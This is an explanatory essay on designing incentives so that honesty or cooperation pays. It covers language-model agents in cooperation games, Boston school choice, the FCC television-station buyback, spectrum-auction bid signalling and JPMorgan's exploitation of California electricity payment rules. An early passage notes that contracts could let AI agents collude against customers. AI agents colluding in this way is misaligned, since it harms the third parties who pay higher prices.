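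A contract can reverse this. Suppose both agents agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2. The first agent's payoffs then change as follows:

| First agent's action | Other cooperates, no contract | Other defects, no contract | Other cooperates, contract | Other defects, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation is now best for each agent whatever the other does, even if neither cares about the other. Under mediation, agents can let a third party act for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating if both agents delegate and defecting otherwise. Delegating is then safe because the mediator won't cooperate with an agent that hasn't delegated and might exploit that cooperation. The other two arrangements rely on agents to reward and punish each other. Under repetition, the same agents meet again and can retaliate.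 Under reputation, agents meet new partners who can see how they have behaved.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements have an equilibrium in which the agents reach the better outcome. In practice, the models reached it much more often under some than under others. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, gives average scores on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

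| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.227 |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.801 |

Tewolde suggests that contracts did best because they make the changes in payoffs explicit. Under reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess from it what the partner is like and decide how to respond. Extra information about partners' partners lowered the scores. The ranking covers only one or two versions of each arrangement, and a reputation system with clearer norms might do better.

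The researchers also simulated what happens when owners switch to whichever models earn the most. Without any arrangement, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out, and the average score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated well took over, and the scores rose to between 0.99 and 1. Copying successful models can spread good behaviour as easily as bad if the rules reward it. But this test only changes how common each of the six models is, and no model learns a new strategy. The games also offer at most a handful of actions, so there are no loopholes to find.

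Contracts and mediation work by changing payoffs and choices, but they also need a reliable way to detect defection. The software that runs the games always detects who defected, and it collects every payment. Outside a game, people may be unable to tell who defected, as with the two software agents whose effort neither firm could observe.

A contract that benefits the agents who sign it may harm others. Suppose the two Cournot firms can sign a contract that makes a firm pay its rival 300 if it produces any of the rival's product. A firm would gain only 200 by breaking the division of the market, so both would stick to their own products even in a single round. Each would earn 1,800, and customers would pay 70 instead of 63.3. Tewolde acknowledges that agents can cooperate in this way, and is studying whether such arrangements can support useful cooperation without also helping agents collude.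 Until there is a way to do this, a platform that enforces contracts between agents will have to decide which ones are harmful and prohibit them.

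## Markets where honesty was made the best strategy: school choice and the American spectrum buyback

Public authorities have redesigned incentives for people with much more at stake than a simulated firm's profits. In 2005 Boston changed how it assigns children to schools so that parents could safely rank schools in their true order of preference. In 2016 and 2017 the United States government bought back television licences in an auction where honest bidding was the best strategy for anyone who owned one station. Both designs were strategy-proof for the participants their designers had modelled, meaning that they made honesty the best strategy for those participants, and they did so without a detector or a list of offences.

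### Three pupils and three schools

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo apply to three schools, Park, Hill and North, with one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer Park, then Hill, then North. Cleo prefers Hill, then Park, then North. Each school has a fixed order of priority. In Boston, this depended mainly on whether a child already had a place or a sibling at the school, lived within walking distance, and drew a good lottery number. Park's order is Ben, Ana, Cleo, and Hill's is Ana, Cleo, Ben.

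Under Boston's old procedure, each school first gave its places to the pupils who had listed it first, in order of priority, and those places were final. Any remaining places went to pupils who had listed the school second, and so on. If all three pupils are honest, Ben gets Park and Cleo gets Hill. Ana has the highest priority at Hill, but she lists it second and it is already full, so she ends up at North. She would get Hill if she listed it first.

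Under *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied in 1962, places stay provisional until the end. Each pupil applies to her first choice, and each school holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, which compares them with the pupils it already holds. Park holds Ben and rejects Ana. Ana applies to Hill, which now rejects Cleo because Ana has higher priority. Cleo then applies to Park, which keeps Ben, so she goes to North.

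| Pupil | Old procedure, all honest | Old procedure, Ana lists Hill first | Deferred acceptance, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | Hill | Hill |
| Ben | Park | Park | Park |
| Cleo | Hill | North | North |

Ana can safely rank Park first under deferred acceptance, because a rejection there doesn't lower her priority at Hill. Economists proved in the early 1980s that no pupil can get a better school by submitting a dishonest list. Cleo does worse under the change, but only because she no longer benefits from Ana's failure to rank schools strategically.

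The proof covers only pupils. Boston's schools had no decisions to make, because the central administration set their priorities. An outcome is stable if no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, note that where schools choose their own pupils, no mechanism that always produces stable outcomes is strategy-proof for the schools.

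### Who gamed the old procedure and who lost

The Boston Globe reported on the weaknesses of the old procedure in 2003, and the school department invited the four economists to discuss them. Officials accepted that parents might be gaming the system but wanted evidence from the city's own data, so Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues analysed 15,135 applications for kindergarten, sixth grade and ninth grade in the 2001–02 school year.

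Of these pupils, 81 per cent got the school they had listed first, which made the procedure look successful. But parents had good reason not to list their true favourite. In its own guide, the school department suggested that they "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the west of the city advised members to put either a less popular school first, or a popular one first and a safe one second.

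The second piece of advice holds because a school fills up in the first step if more pupils list it first than it has places, so nobody who lists it second can get in. Listing such a school second is therefore a mistake whatever the family wants, so researchers can spot it without knowing the family's true preferences. The table gives figures for five schools with too few places.

| School | Admits from | Places | Listed first | Listed second |
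|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyndon | One zone | 50 | 151 | 45 |
| Quincy | One zone | 112 | 187 | 35 |
| Hernandez | Whole city | 42 | 115 | 84 |
| Young Achievers | Whole city | 38 | 132 | 79 |
| Timilty | Whole city | 263 | 618 | 536 |

Most parents seem to have known not to list the Lyndon or the Quincy second. Far more made that mistake with the citywide schools, perhaps because they had no neighbourhood group to warn them.

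Of the 2,910 pupils who listed two of these oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, 782 (27 per cent) got no school on their list, compared with less than 2 per cent of other pupils. The gap exaggerates the harm from the mistake, because families who wanted popular schools faced worse odds anyway and many others had a guaranteed place. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues reran the procedure without the wasted second choice, only 63 of the 782 got a school they had listed, 46 of them applying for ninth grade. This is a lower bound on the harm, since it counts only one kind of mistake.

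The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategy-proof procedure in May 2005, mainly because families could list their true choices without risking their chances. The School Committee voted for it in July. Payzant also argued that the change would protect parents who didn't strategise or did it badly. Officials could give simple advice and learn from the lists which schools families really wanted. At a public hearing, a parent who had been through the process 12 times described having to tell other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice".

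Boston had to accept that its new school assignment procedure would look worse on one measure. If parents had kept submitting the same lists, the share of elementary pupils getting their listed first choice would have fallen from 77.9 to 73.7 per cent. The old figure was higher partly because the old procedure gave priority to whichever school parents listed first, whether or not it was their true first choice.

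Making honesty safe also didn't settle who should get which school. Boston considered another strategy-proof procedure, called top trading cycles, which lets pupils swap priorities. Suppose Ana has the highest priority at Park but prefers Hill, while Ben has the highest priority at Hill but prefers Park. Top trading cycles lets them swap. Deferred acceptance can prevent the swap if a third pupil, Cleo, wants Park most and has priority over Ben there. Park rejects Ben, who falls back on Hill. Hill then rejects Ana, who falls back on Park and pushes Cleo out. Cleo gains nothing from this, and Ana and Ben each get the school they like less. Payzant still preferred deferred acceptance, reasoning that a priority based on having a sibling at a school arguably shouldn't be traded away.

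Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues had proposed both alternatives. Their study is good evidence that the old procedure rewarded gaming, but its data come from before the change, so it can't show how honestly parents ranked schools afterwards.

### Short lists bring strategy back

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that families can list every school they would accept. Boston's old form had room for only five, but the proposed replacement let families list as many as they wished. If a district adopts deferred acceptance but keeps the lists short, families again have to strategise about which schools to list.

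Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo may each list only two schools. If Cleo honestly lists her top two choices, Hill and Park, both reject her and she gets no school. She does better by listing Hill and North. The limit hurts pupils with low priority, who need more fallbacks and have to guess which schools will be full. It doesn't affect Ben, who has the highest priority at his favourite school.

Parents can also act outside the procedure. A family that moves closer to a popular school gains priority there without misreporting anything. Honest ranking is still its best strategy after the move, but only families that can afford the rent can gain priority this way.

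### People who misreport for no gain

Some people misreport their preferences even when honesty is clearly best. Graduate psychology programmes in Israel introduced a centralised match in 2014, and some offered both funded and unfunded places, which applicants ranked separately. The organisers told applicants in many ways that honest ranking was safe, and applicants knew that their lists would stay private and that the funding was unconditional. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer still found, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, that a large fraction ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same programme. Anyone who did this and qualified for both gave up the funding and gained nothing in return.

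Weaker applicants did this more often. Applicants with no chance of funding lost nothing by it, so the mistake hurt only some of the people who made it. But the comparison detects only one kind of misreport, and applicants may have made others that nobody can identify without knowing what they wanted.

An experiment avoids this problem because researchers set the value of each result themselves. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 American medical students who had just been through the national match that assigns new doctors to hospitals. In a similar matching task with real rewards, 23 per cent misreported their preferences. Rees-Jones (2018), in *Suboptimal behavior in strategy-proof mechanisms*, also found evidence that some students try to game the real match, although they can't gain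 by it.

*The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that people tend to misreport more if they score lower on cognitive ability or expect stronger competition. An applicant who expects to be rejected may think that aiming lower will improve her chances, as it did under Boston's old procedure. So a strategy-proof rule reduces the advantage of sophisticated participants but doesn't remove it.

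### Making the best strategy obvious

One response is to look for rules that let people see that honesty is best without working through a proof. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where any other strategy would depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy. Li shows that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those whose advantage a person with limited reasoning ability can recognise.

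A sealed second-price auction fails this test. For a bidder who values the item at 10, the best outcome of bidding 13 is winning it for nothing, a gain of 10, while the worst outcome of honestly bidding 10 is losing and gaining nothing. To see that 10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the results of both bids for each bid the rival might make.

A rising-price clock auction passes the test. While the price is below 10, a bidder who values the item at 10 is certain to get nothing by leaving and can't lose by staying until the price reaches 10. Once the price is above 10, the bidder can't gain by staying. In Li's experiment, people bid closer to the honest strategy in this format, according to *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2022), which attempted to replicate the experiment.

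School choice is harder to simplify. If Cleo submits her honest list, the worst she can get is North. If she lists Park first, the best she can get is Park, which she prefers to North. Lying can never help her, but she can't tell that by comparing the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. In 2018 Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that stable matching mechanisms in general aren't obviously strategy-proof. A school district that wants to respect priorities therefore has to rely partly on parents believing its advice.

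### Falling prices for television stations

The American auction of 2016–17 did meet Li's standard for owners of a single station. Congress had authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, to buy licences from television stations and sell the freed frequencies to mobile phone companies. Stations that kept their licences would move closer together on the remaining channels. The FCC paid $10.1 billion to 175 stations, most of which went off the air, and the phone companies paid $19.6 billion for the frequencies.

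A VCG auction would also have made honesty the best strategy for each single-station owner, but nobody could calculate the payments. Nearby stations can't use the same channel, and many can't use neighbouring channels either, so the FCC had to satisfy more than a million restrictions. Each VCG payment is the difference between two very large totals. Milgrom and Segal (2020) explain in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that, with 2,000 stations, an error of 1 per cent in either total would change a payment by 20 times the value of an average station.

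The FCC, which Milgrom and Segal advised, instead offered each station a high price and lowered it over many rounds. Stations that reached more people or were harder to fit alongside others got higher offers. Whenever the FCC cut a station's price, the owner could accept the new price and stay in the auction, or leave for good and remain on the air. Before each cut, software checked whether there was still a channel for that station. If it couldn't find one, the FCC stopped cutting and bought the licence at the current price.

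Suppose a station is worth $40 million to its sole owner. If the owner leaves when the offer is $50 million, hoping to force a better one, the auction goes on without the station and the owner loses a chance to sell at a profit. If the owner stays in after the offer falls to $35 million, the station may sell at a loss. The best strategy is therefore to stay until the price falls below $40 million and then leave. To follow this strategy, the owner only needs to know that prices never rise and that leaving is always allowed. The owner doesn't need to understand how the FCC sets prices or trust it to follow its own formula.

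Milgrom and Segal also prove that no group of single-station owners can change their bids together to benefit every one of them. But an owner that isn't going to sell can still help another by leaving early. Its station takes up a channel sooner, so the software may find no room for the other station while that station's price is still high. The owner that leaves gains nothing from this unless the other shares the money, but a firm that owns both stations keeps all of it.

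### Owners who could hold stations back

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three stations, only one of which can stay on the air. One firm owns two stations, worth 100 and 300 to it. Another firm owns the third, worth 500. All three get the same offer, which starts at 900 and falls.

If everyone bids honestly, the station worth 500 leaves when the price reaches 500 and takes the only channel. The FCC then buys the other two for 500 each. But the first firm can withdraw its station worth 300 at the start. That station takes the channel, and the FCC has to buy the other two for 900 each.

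| | Honest bidding | First firm withholds a station |
|---|---|---|
| Price per station | 500 | 900 |
| First firm's profit | 600 | 800 |
| Second firm's profit | 0 | 400 |
| Cost to the FCC | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Value of the stations that close | 400 | 600 |

The FCC gets two licences either way, but it pays 800 more and a more valuable station goes off the air. The first firm has broken no rule, since owners were free to keep their stations.

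In general, let s be the base price at which the second firm's station would leave. The price offered to any station is the base price times a weight φ, which is larger for stations that reach more people or are harder to fit in. If the base price starts at 900, then withholding station 3 to raise the price of station 1 is profitable when

$$(900 - s)\,\varphi_1 > s\,\varphi_3 - v_3$$

where v₃ is what station 3 is worth to the firm if it stays on the air. The left side is the extra money for station 1, and the right side is the profit the firm gives up by not selling station 3. In the example, the firm gains 400 and gives up 200. A firm does best by withholding a station with a low weight and selling one with a high weight.

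The proof that honest bidding is best holds for an owner with one station to sell. But of the 1,670 stations that Doraszelski and colleagues studied, 1,368 belonged to a firm with at least one other station somewhere in the country, and 498 shared an owner with another station in the same local market. Most of these firms had owned several stations since long before the auction.

### What owners did and what a model adds

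Between 2011 and 2015, three private equity firms bought 48 stations for at least $380 million. They sold 19 of them in the auction for about $1.1 billion. Soon afterwards, they sold another 26 to other buyers at a small overall loss. Doraszelski and colleagues see this as consistent with withholding, because a firm that only wanted to resell stations to the government would have tried to sell them all in the auction.

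Such sales are weak evidence of strategic withholding, though, because a firm that bids honestly also keeps any station whose price falls too low. The three firms actually sold 19 stations, which is close to the average in Doraszelski and colleagues' own simulation both when everyone bids honestly (18.7) and when owners withhold stations strategically (18.5).

The estimates of what withholding cost come entirely from this simulation. Doraszelski and colleagues used financial data and past sales to estimate what each station was worth to its owner, and drew 100 sets of possible values to allow for uncertainty. In each local market, they let firms with several stations either bid honestly or withhold some, and searched for every equilibrium. They then compared the payouts in these equilibria with those under honest bidding.

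They did this for two amounts of spectrum. The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz (MHz), but stations wanted $86.4 billion and phone companies offered only $23.1 billion. It reduced the target three times and finally cleared 84 MHz.

| | 126 MHz | 84 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated payout, honest bidding | $15.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Simulated payout, strategic withholding | $22.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
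| Increase | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| Fewest stations owners must withhold | 39 | 29 |

Withholding a few dozen stations was enough to raise payouts across the country. In one simulated auction in Philadelphia, a private equity firm withheld a station worth $230,000. It gave up a profit of about $41 million on that station but gained about $52 million on its other one, and total payouts in the city rose by more than $500 million. Owners of single stations gained almost as much in percentage terms as firms with several, so few sellers had reason to object.

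For 84 MHz, the model predicts payouts of $2.8 billion, far below the $10.1 billion the FCC actually paid. One reason is that the model assumes every eligible station took part, when only 898 of the 1,670 did. Using the actual participants raises the prediction to about $4.8 billion, still less than half the real figure. The model also leaves out firms that withhold a station in one city to raise prices in another, so Doraszelski and colleagues think they have understated the effect of withholding. The simulation is strong evidence that withholding could be profitable, but weaker evidence of how much the government lost, because a model that misses more than half of the payout can't establish how much of the $10.1 billion was due to withholding.

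American law already limited how many stations a firm could own in one local market. Those rules were meant to protect competition for advertising, and they exempted low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48 stations the private equity firms bought. One of the firms bought 11 stations in the Pittsburgh market.

Doraszelski and colleagues propose a change to the auction rules. A firm with several stations could no longer withdraw only those unlikely to earn much in the auction. If it owned a large station and a small one, for example, it couldn't withdraw just the small one to raise the price of the large one. In their simulations, the change removes 71 to 89 per cent of the increase in payouts. The rule works only if the FCC knows which stations have the same owner, so a firm could try to avoid it by registering each station under a different company, much as bidders use false names.

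## Markets where each rule change drew a new strategy: spectrum sales and California electricity

The FCC ran the buyback auction only once, so it had no chance to try better rules. But it has sold spectrum to phone companies many times since 1994, and California's electricity market runs every day, so designers and bidders in both markets have had years to respond to each other. The designers relied mainly on setting payoffs, and bidders still kept finding gaps in the rules.

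### Selling all the licences at once

A phone company that wants to cover New England would like to know what Boston will cost before deciding how much to pay for Providence. The FCC therefore offers hundreds of licences together in a *simultaneous ascending auction*. In each round, a company can raise the highest bid on any licence. Every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bid on any of them, so a company that is outbid on Boston can still bid on Chicago.

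This format rewards waiting. A company that stays silent for fifty rounds learns what its rivals want without raising any price or revealing its own plans. The FCC responded with an *activity rule*, which takes away the right to bid later from companies that bid too little now. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, give the formula:

$$e_{r+1} = \min\left(e_r,\ \frac{a_r}{q_r}\right)$$

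Here e_r is a company's eligibility in round r, the total size of the licences it may bid on. Its activity, a_r, is the total size of the licences on which it bids or already has the highest bid, and q_r is the share of its eligibility it must use. The FCC measures size mostly by population and bandwidth. In one early sale it set q_r at 0.6 and later raised it to 0.8 and 0.95. When q_r is 0.6, a company with an eligibility of 100 keeps all of it if it is active on licences totalling 60. If it is active on only 48, its eligibility falls to 80 and cannot rise again.

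The activity rule counts how much a company bids on, whether or not it wants those licences. Suppose a company wants New York but doesn't want to drive up the price there. It can bid on Chicago, where it expects someone to outbid it, and move to New York late in the auction with its eligibility intact. This is called *parking*. David Salant, who advised the phone company GTE in one of the first sales, reported that GTE's team parked bids to hide which licences it valued most and to lower their final prices.

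Parking was cheap because the early sales had no minimum opening bids. The FCC later introduced them, so a company that parks may now have to buy a licence it doesn't want. Bajari and Yeo point out this risk but don't measure how much parking it prevented.

### Messages in the last three digits

FCC rules forbid companies that have applied for the same markets from discussing their bidding strategies. But in the early sales everyone could see every bid and who had made it, so companies could communicate through their bids.

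In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) studied the "DEF" sale of 1996–97, named after the three blocks of frequencies on offer. The FCC sold 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. USWest and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had led with $287,000 since round 24. USWest used the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was retaliation for competing in Rochester. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, and two rounds later it bid on Rochester again. USWest responded with $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market where McLeod was leading. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for $69,000 but gave up Rochester, which USWest won for $1,059,000.

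The digits cost almost nothing to send, since bids were often in the millions. A company could withdraw the punishing bid afterwards, so its rival got the message without having to pay more.

The threat also worked without a code. NextWave and NorthCoast were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast suddenly bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave paid $256,000 more than its earlier bid to keep Harrisburg, and NorthCoast won Canton. (The "011" was only NorthCoast's usual signature.)

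Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for such episodes. They found 37, of which 23 used codes. In 19 of the 37, the punishing company quickly won the licence it was defending. They may have missed some of the most effective threats, because they excluded many cases in which a rival gave in at once, which left little evidence.

Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 licences, covering about 40 per cent of the spectrum by population. On the D and E blocks they paid $2.52 per person covered, while everyone else paid $4.34. Sprint accounts for part of the gap, because it didn't signal and paid $6.16. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate $3.06 for the companies that signalled and $4.41 for the others. On the F block, which the FCC reserved for smaller companies, the adjusted figures are $1.23 and $1.47.

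If Cramton and Schwartz count only the licences that companies won straight after a successful threat, the government lost just $12 million to $18 million in a sale that raised over $2 billion. They argue that this method misses most of the damage, because companies made threats where competition was fiercest and prices were high anyway, and a company known to retaliate may have faced less competition everywhere else. This is plausible, but such damage is hard to prove. The six companies could have paid less simply because they were better at bidding, and Cramton and Schwartz acknowledge that their evidence of signalling is circumstantial.

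### Why sharing paid

Signals are worth sending only if companies gain by dividing the licences between them. Cramton and Schwartz show that they do, using a small example in which two companies bid for two identical licences. Each company values the two licences equally and thinks the other's value per licence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The price of both starts at zero and rises until the companies want no more than two licences in total.

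Suppose one company values each licence at 60. If it competes for both, it wins them when the rival's value is below 60 and pays the rival's value for each, for an average gain of 36. If each company settles for one licence at the start, the price stays at zero and the company gains 60. For any value v, competing brings an average gain of v²/100 and sharing brings v, so sharing is better whenever v is below 100.

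A sealed-bid version of this auction also has an equilibrium in which both companies bid honestly for two licences. In the open version, under fairly standard assumptions, sharing is the only equilibrium, because each company can see the other reduce its demand and respond immediately. With hundreds of different licences, companies also have to work out who gets which, and the signals helped them do this.

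### Fixed increments and hidden names

The FCC responded by restricting bids to a short menu of fixed increments from its sixteenth spectrum auction onwards. Companies could no longer type in an amount, so they couldn't end a bid with "378". The FCC also limited bid withdrawals.

Menus didn't remove the gain from sharing, and they didn't stop companies from retaliating without a code, as Cramton and Schwartz had warned. In a 2006 sale, T-Mobile had led on Hawaii for about sixty rounds when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In the next round, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where it bid only that once. Cavalier recovered Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

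The FCC had decided to hide bidders' names in that sale only if competition looked weak, which it defined as bidders starting with a total eligibility of less than 3 times the size of all the licences. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. In the next big sale, in 2008, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence until the auction was over, so a company could still retaliate but had to guess which rival to target.

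Bajari and Yeo compared four large sales. The table shows how many bids were exactly the minimum allowed and how many were more than 5 per cent above it. Companies can use these higher bids, called "jump bids", to intimidate rivals.

| Sale | Amounts | Names | Bids at the minimum | Jump bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Free choice | Public | 51.3% | 4.3% |
| 2000–01 | Menu | Public | 98.9% | 1.0% |
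| 2006 | Menu | Public | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 2008 | Menu | Hidden | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, since for most licences in 2008 the menu had only one amount on it.

Another test checks whether a company's choices are consistent. Suppose Denver costs 40 and Boston costs 50, and a company bids on Denver. In the next round Boston costs 60, Denver still costs 40, and the company switches to Boston. If Boston is worth an extra 20 to the company, it was also worth an extra 10, so the earlier bid on Denver wasn't a straightforward attempt to buy what it wanted and may have been parking. In the first sale, some companies failed this test in nearly every round of the first half. In the 2008 sale, there were no failures in most rounds after the 33rd.

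Bajari and Yeo also counted bids that looked like retaliation in the last two sales. Their strictest definition gave 38 episodes in 2006 and 17 in 2008, and their loosest gave 317 and 275. Companies made more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the rate per bid fell by about four fifths on the strict definition and three fifths on the loose one. Some of the 2008 episodes were probably coincidences, because companies couldn't see who had outbid them. Some of the 2006 episodes presumably were too, so the counts don't reliably measure how much retaliation there was.

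These comparisons suggest that the new rules made signalling harder. But the companies, licences and minimum bids also changed between sales, and Bajari and Yeo say that companies may have found less obvious ways to collude. The phone company MetroPCS also objected that secrecy would make it harder for small firms to reassure their lenders, which they do by pointing to the other companies bidding for the same licences.

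### A guarantee against running at a loss

California's electricity market shows a faster version of the cycle. An independent operator, CAISO, buys most of its power a day ahead and adjusts the plan on the day. It normally pays power plants the market price. If it schedules a plant that asked for $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and the market price turns out to be $30, it adds a *make-whole payment* of $20 per MWh. Plants can then offer power without worrying that they will have to run at a loss.

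This example comes from the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American regulator of wholesale electricity markets, settled an investigation of a JPMorgan subsidiary. According to the order, the guarantee covered what a plant asked for rather than what it spent. A plant could ask for up to twice its estimated cost for the lowest output at which it could run reliably.

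When JPMorgan bought the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several gas plants built in the 1950s and 1960s. The plants usually cost more to run than the market paid for their electricity. In 2010, JPMorgan rented two similar units at Huntington Beach, partly to learn how the market worked. It lost money on them for eight months, then changed how it bid in September.

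One of these units had a minimum output of 91 megawatts (MW) and a maximum of about 225. JPMorgan asked for $8,199 (about $90 per MWh) for an hour at minimum output, when the market price was usually $30 to $35. But it offered to *pay* the operator $30 for each MWh above the minimum, the lowest bid the rules allowed. An hour at full output then appeared to cost $8,199 minus $4,020, or about $19 per MWh, so the operator's software scheduled the unit.

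On the day itself, JPMorgan bid slightly above the market price to buy back everything over the minimum. The unit often ended up producing only the 91 MW. The operator then worked out the make-whole payment using this factor:

$$\text{factor} = \frac{\text{energy delivered} - \text{minimum output}}{\text{energy scheduled} - \text{minimum output}}$$

The factor was meant to stop plants from claiming the cost of energy they hadn't delivered. The operator multiplied both the plant's market revenue and its bids for energy above the minimum by this factor. For a unit running at minimum output the factor was zero, so the revenue and the −$30 bids dropped out of the calculation, and the operator paid the full $8,199.

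Suppose the market price was $33 on both days. The unit earned $7,425 from the original sale and paid $4,422 to buy back the energy it wouldn't produce, which left $3,003. With the make-whole payment, it collected $11,202 for an hour of power that cost about $4,100 to produce.

Actual results varied from hour to hour but followed the same pattern. On 22 September 2010, one unit lost $34,605 at market prices and received a make-whole payment of $159,987. Over about six months, the two units turned a loss of $7.6 million into a profit of $27 million. JPMorgan forecast internally that its California plants would make a profit of $1.5 billion to $2.0 billion by 2018 if the strategy kept working.

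### Each fix and what came next

In March 2011 the operator asked FERC for an urgent rule change. Its filing, CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011), referred to "observed exploitation" of the make-whole rules. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) cites the operator's estimate that this kind of bidding had already cost electricity buyers $57 million. Under the new rule, the operator would count the revenue from everything a plant had sold above its minimum, even if the plant then bought it back.

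Within weeks, JPMorgan was using two other strategies. In the first, it offered energy at −$30 late in the evening, so the operator scheduled its plants at high output. The operator planned each day separately, so it didn't yet know that JPMorgan would ask $999 for the hours after midnight. The old plants couldn't reduce their output instantly, so the operator had to pay $999 while they slowed down, although the market price was about $12.

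In the second, JPMorgan sold standby services for $1. A plant can provide these only when it is running well above its minimum output. JPMorgan then asked $999 for energy, so the software kept the plant at its minimum, and the operator had to order it manually to produce more. These manual orders paid JPMorgan its asking price. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) reports the operator's figure of $3.6 million for such orders over five days.

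The table lists the main strategies in the 2013 order and the rule changes that addressed them. MISO is the grid operator for the Midwest. JPMorgan "self-schedules" when it agrees to sell at any price.

| Strategy | Rule it used | Rule change | Next similar strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2010: offer energy at −$30, then buy it back | Revenue and negative bids dropped out of the make-whole formula | Mar 2011: count revenue from the full schedule | Apr 2011: −$30 before midnight, $999 after |
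| Jan 2011: self-schedule every third hour and ask $73–98 in between | Plants that can't slow down quickly got their asking price in between | Jun 2011: exclude such losses from make-whole payments | Mar 2012: self-schedule one hour for plants that must run for 24 |
| Apr 2011: −$30 before midnight, $999 after | The operator planned one day at a time | Jun 2011: same exclusion, and count negative bids in full | Mar 2012: −$30 for three hours before midnight for plants that must run for 24 |
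| Apr 2011: sell standby services for $1 and ask $999 for energy | Manual orders paid the asking price | Jun 2011: limit the price of these manual orders | Mar 2012: ask $1,000 and wait for other manual orders |
| Apr 2011, Midwest: bid low a day ahead, then buy back | Compensation grew with the gap between the bid and the market price | May 2011: emergency filing by MISO | None in the order |
| Mar 2012: ask $1,000 and wait for other manual orders | The price limit covered only some manual orders | Aug 2012: extend the limit to orders to run at minimum output | None in the order |

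The 24-hour strategies paid less per hour than the $999 bids but lasted longer. If JPMorgan got the operator to switch on a plant late one evening, it could make the operator keep the plant running for another 21 hours, at twice the estimated cost.

The order describes 12 strategies, eight from 2010–11 and four from 2012. The two operators made four emergency filings in response to JPMorgan's bidding, and California made a fifth filing that asked for quick action. FERC says JPMorgan began ten of the strategies after the agency's enforcement staff had started investigating.

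However, JPMorgan tried four of the strategies between October 2010 and February 2011, before anyone had changed a rule. One of them already used the boundary between two days. After MISO had scheduled a Michigan plant for the last four hours of a Sunday, JPMorgan changed the plant's minimum running time from 4 hours to 20 and raised its price for most of Monday to $1,000. It would have received about $2.5 million for burning $123,000 worth of gas if a MISO employee hadn't intervened. So the bank might have tried the midnight strategy in California even without the March rule change. A capable bidder can look for several gaps at once, and closing one only affects which of them it uses.

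Each change also risked hurting plants that weren't gaming the rules. The operator estimated that excluding the cost of slowing down would have affected only nine units in 2010, by a total of $88,000. But NRG, another power company, objected to the limit on manual orders because a plant could end up unable to provide standby services even if it hadn't bid strategically. In September 2012, JPMorgan complained to FERC that the operator was breaking its own rules by paying too little for manual orders, according to FERC's *Notice of Complaint*. JPMorgan dropped the claim in the settlement.

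### A ban that names no behaviour

In July 2013 the JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts about its bids but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

FERC based its main charge on a general ban on market manipulation rather than on the market's detailed rules. It had adopted the ban after Congress gave it new powers in 2005 in response to Enron's schemes in California. JPMorgan's California bids were within the permitted price range. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices* noted that the bids appeared consistent with the operator's rules and that the payment formulas JPMorgan used were entirely objective. The Michigan plant was an exception, because FERC's staff found that its false minimum running time broke MISO's rules.

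The ban covers fraud and deception in electricity sales if committed with the required intent. FERC's staff argued that JPMorgan's bids were deceptive because they presented its plants to the software as cheap, when the bank expected to lose money at market prices and profit only from payments meant for plants that bid in good faith. FERC had explained in 2006 why it preferred a general standard, writing that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive".

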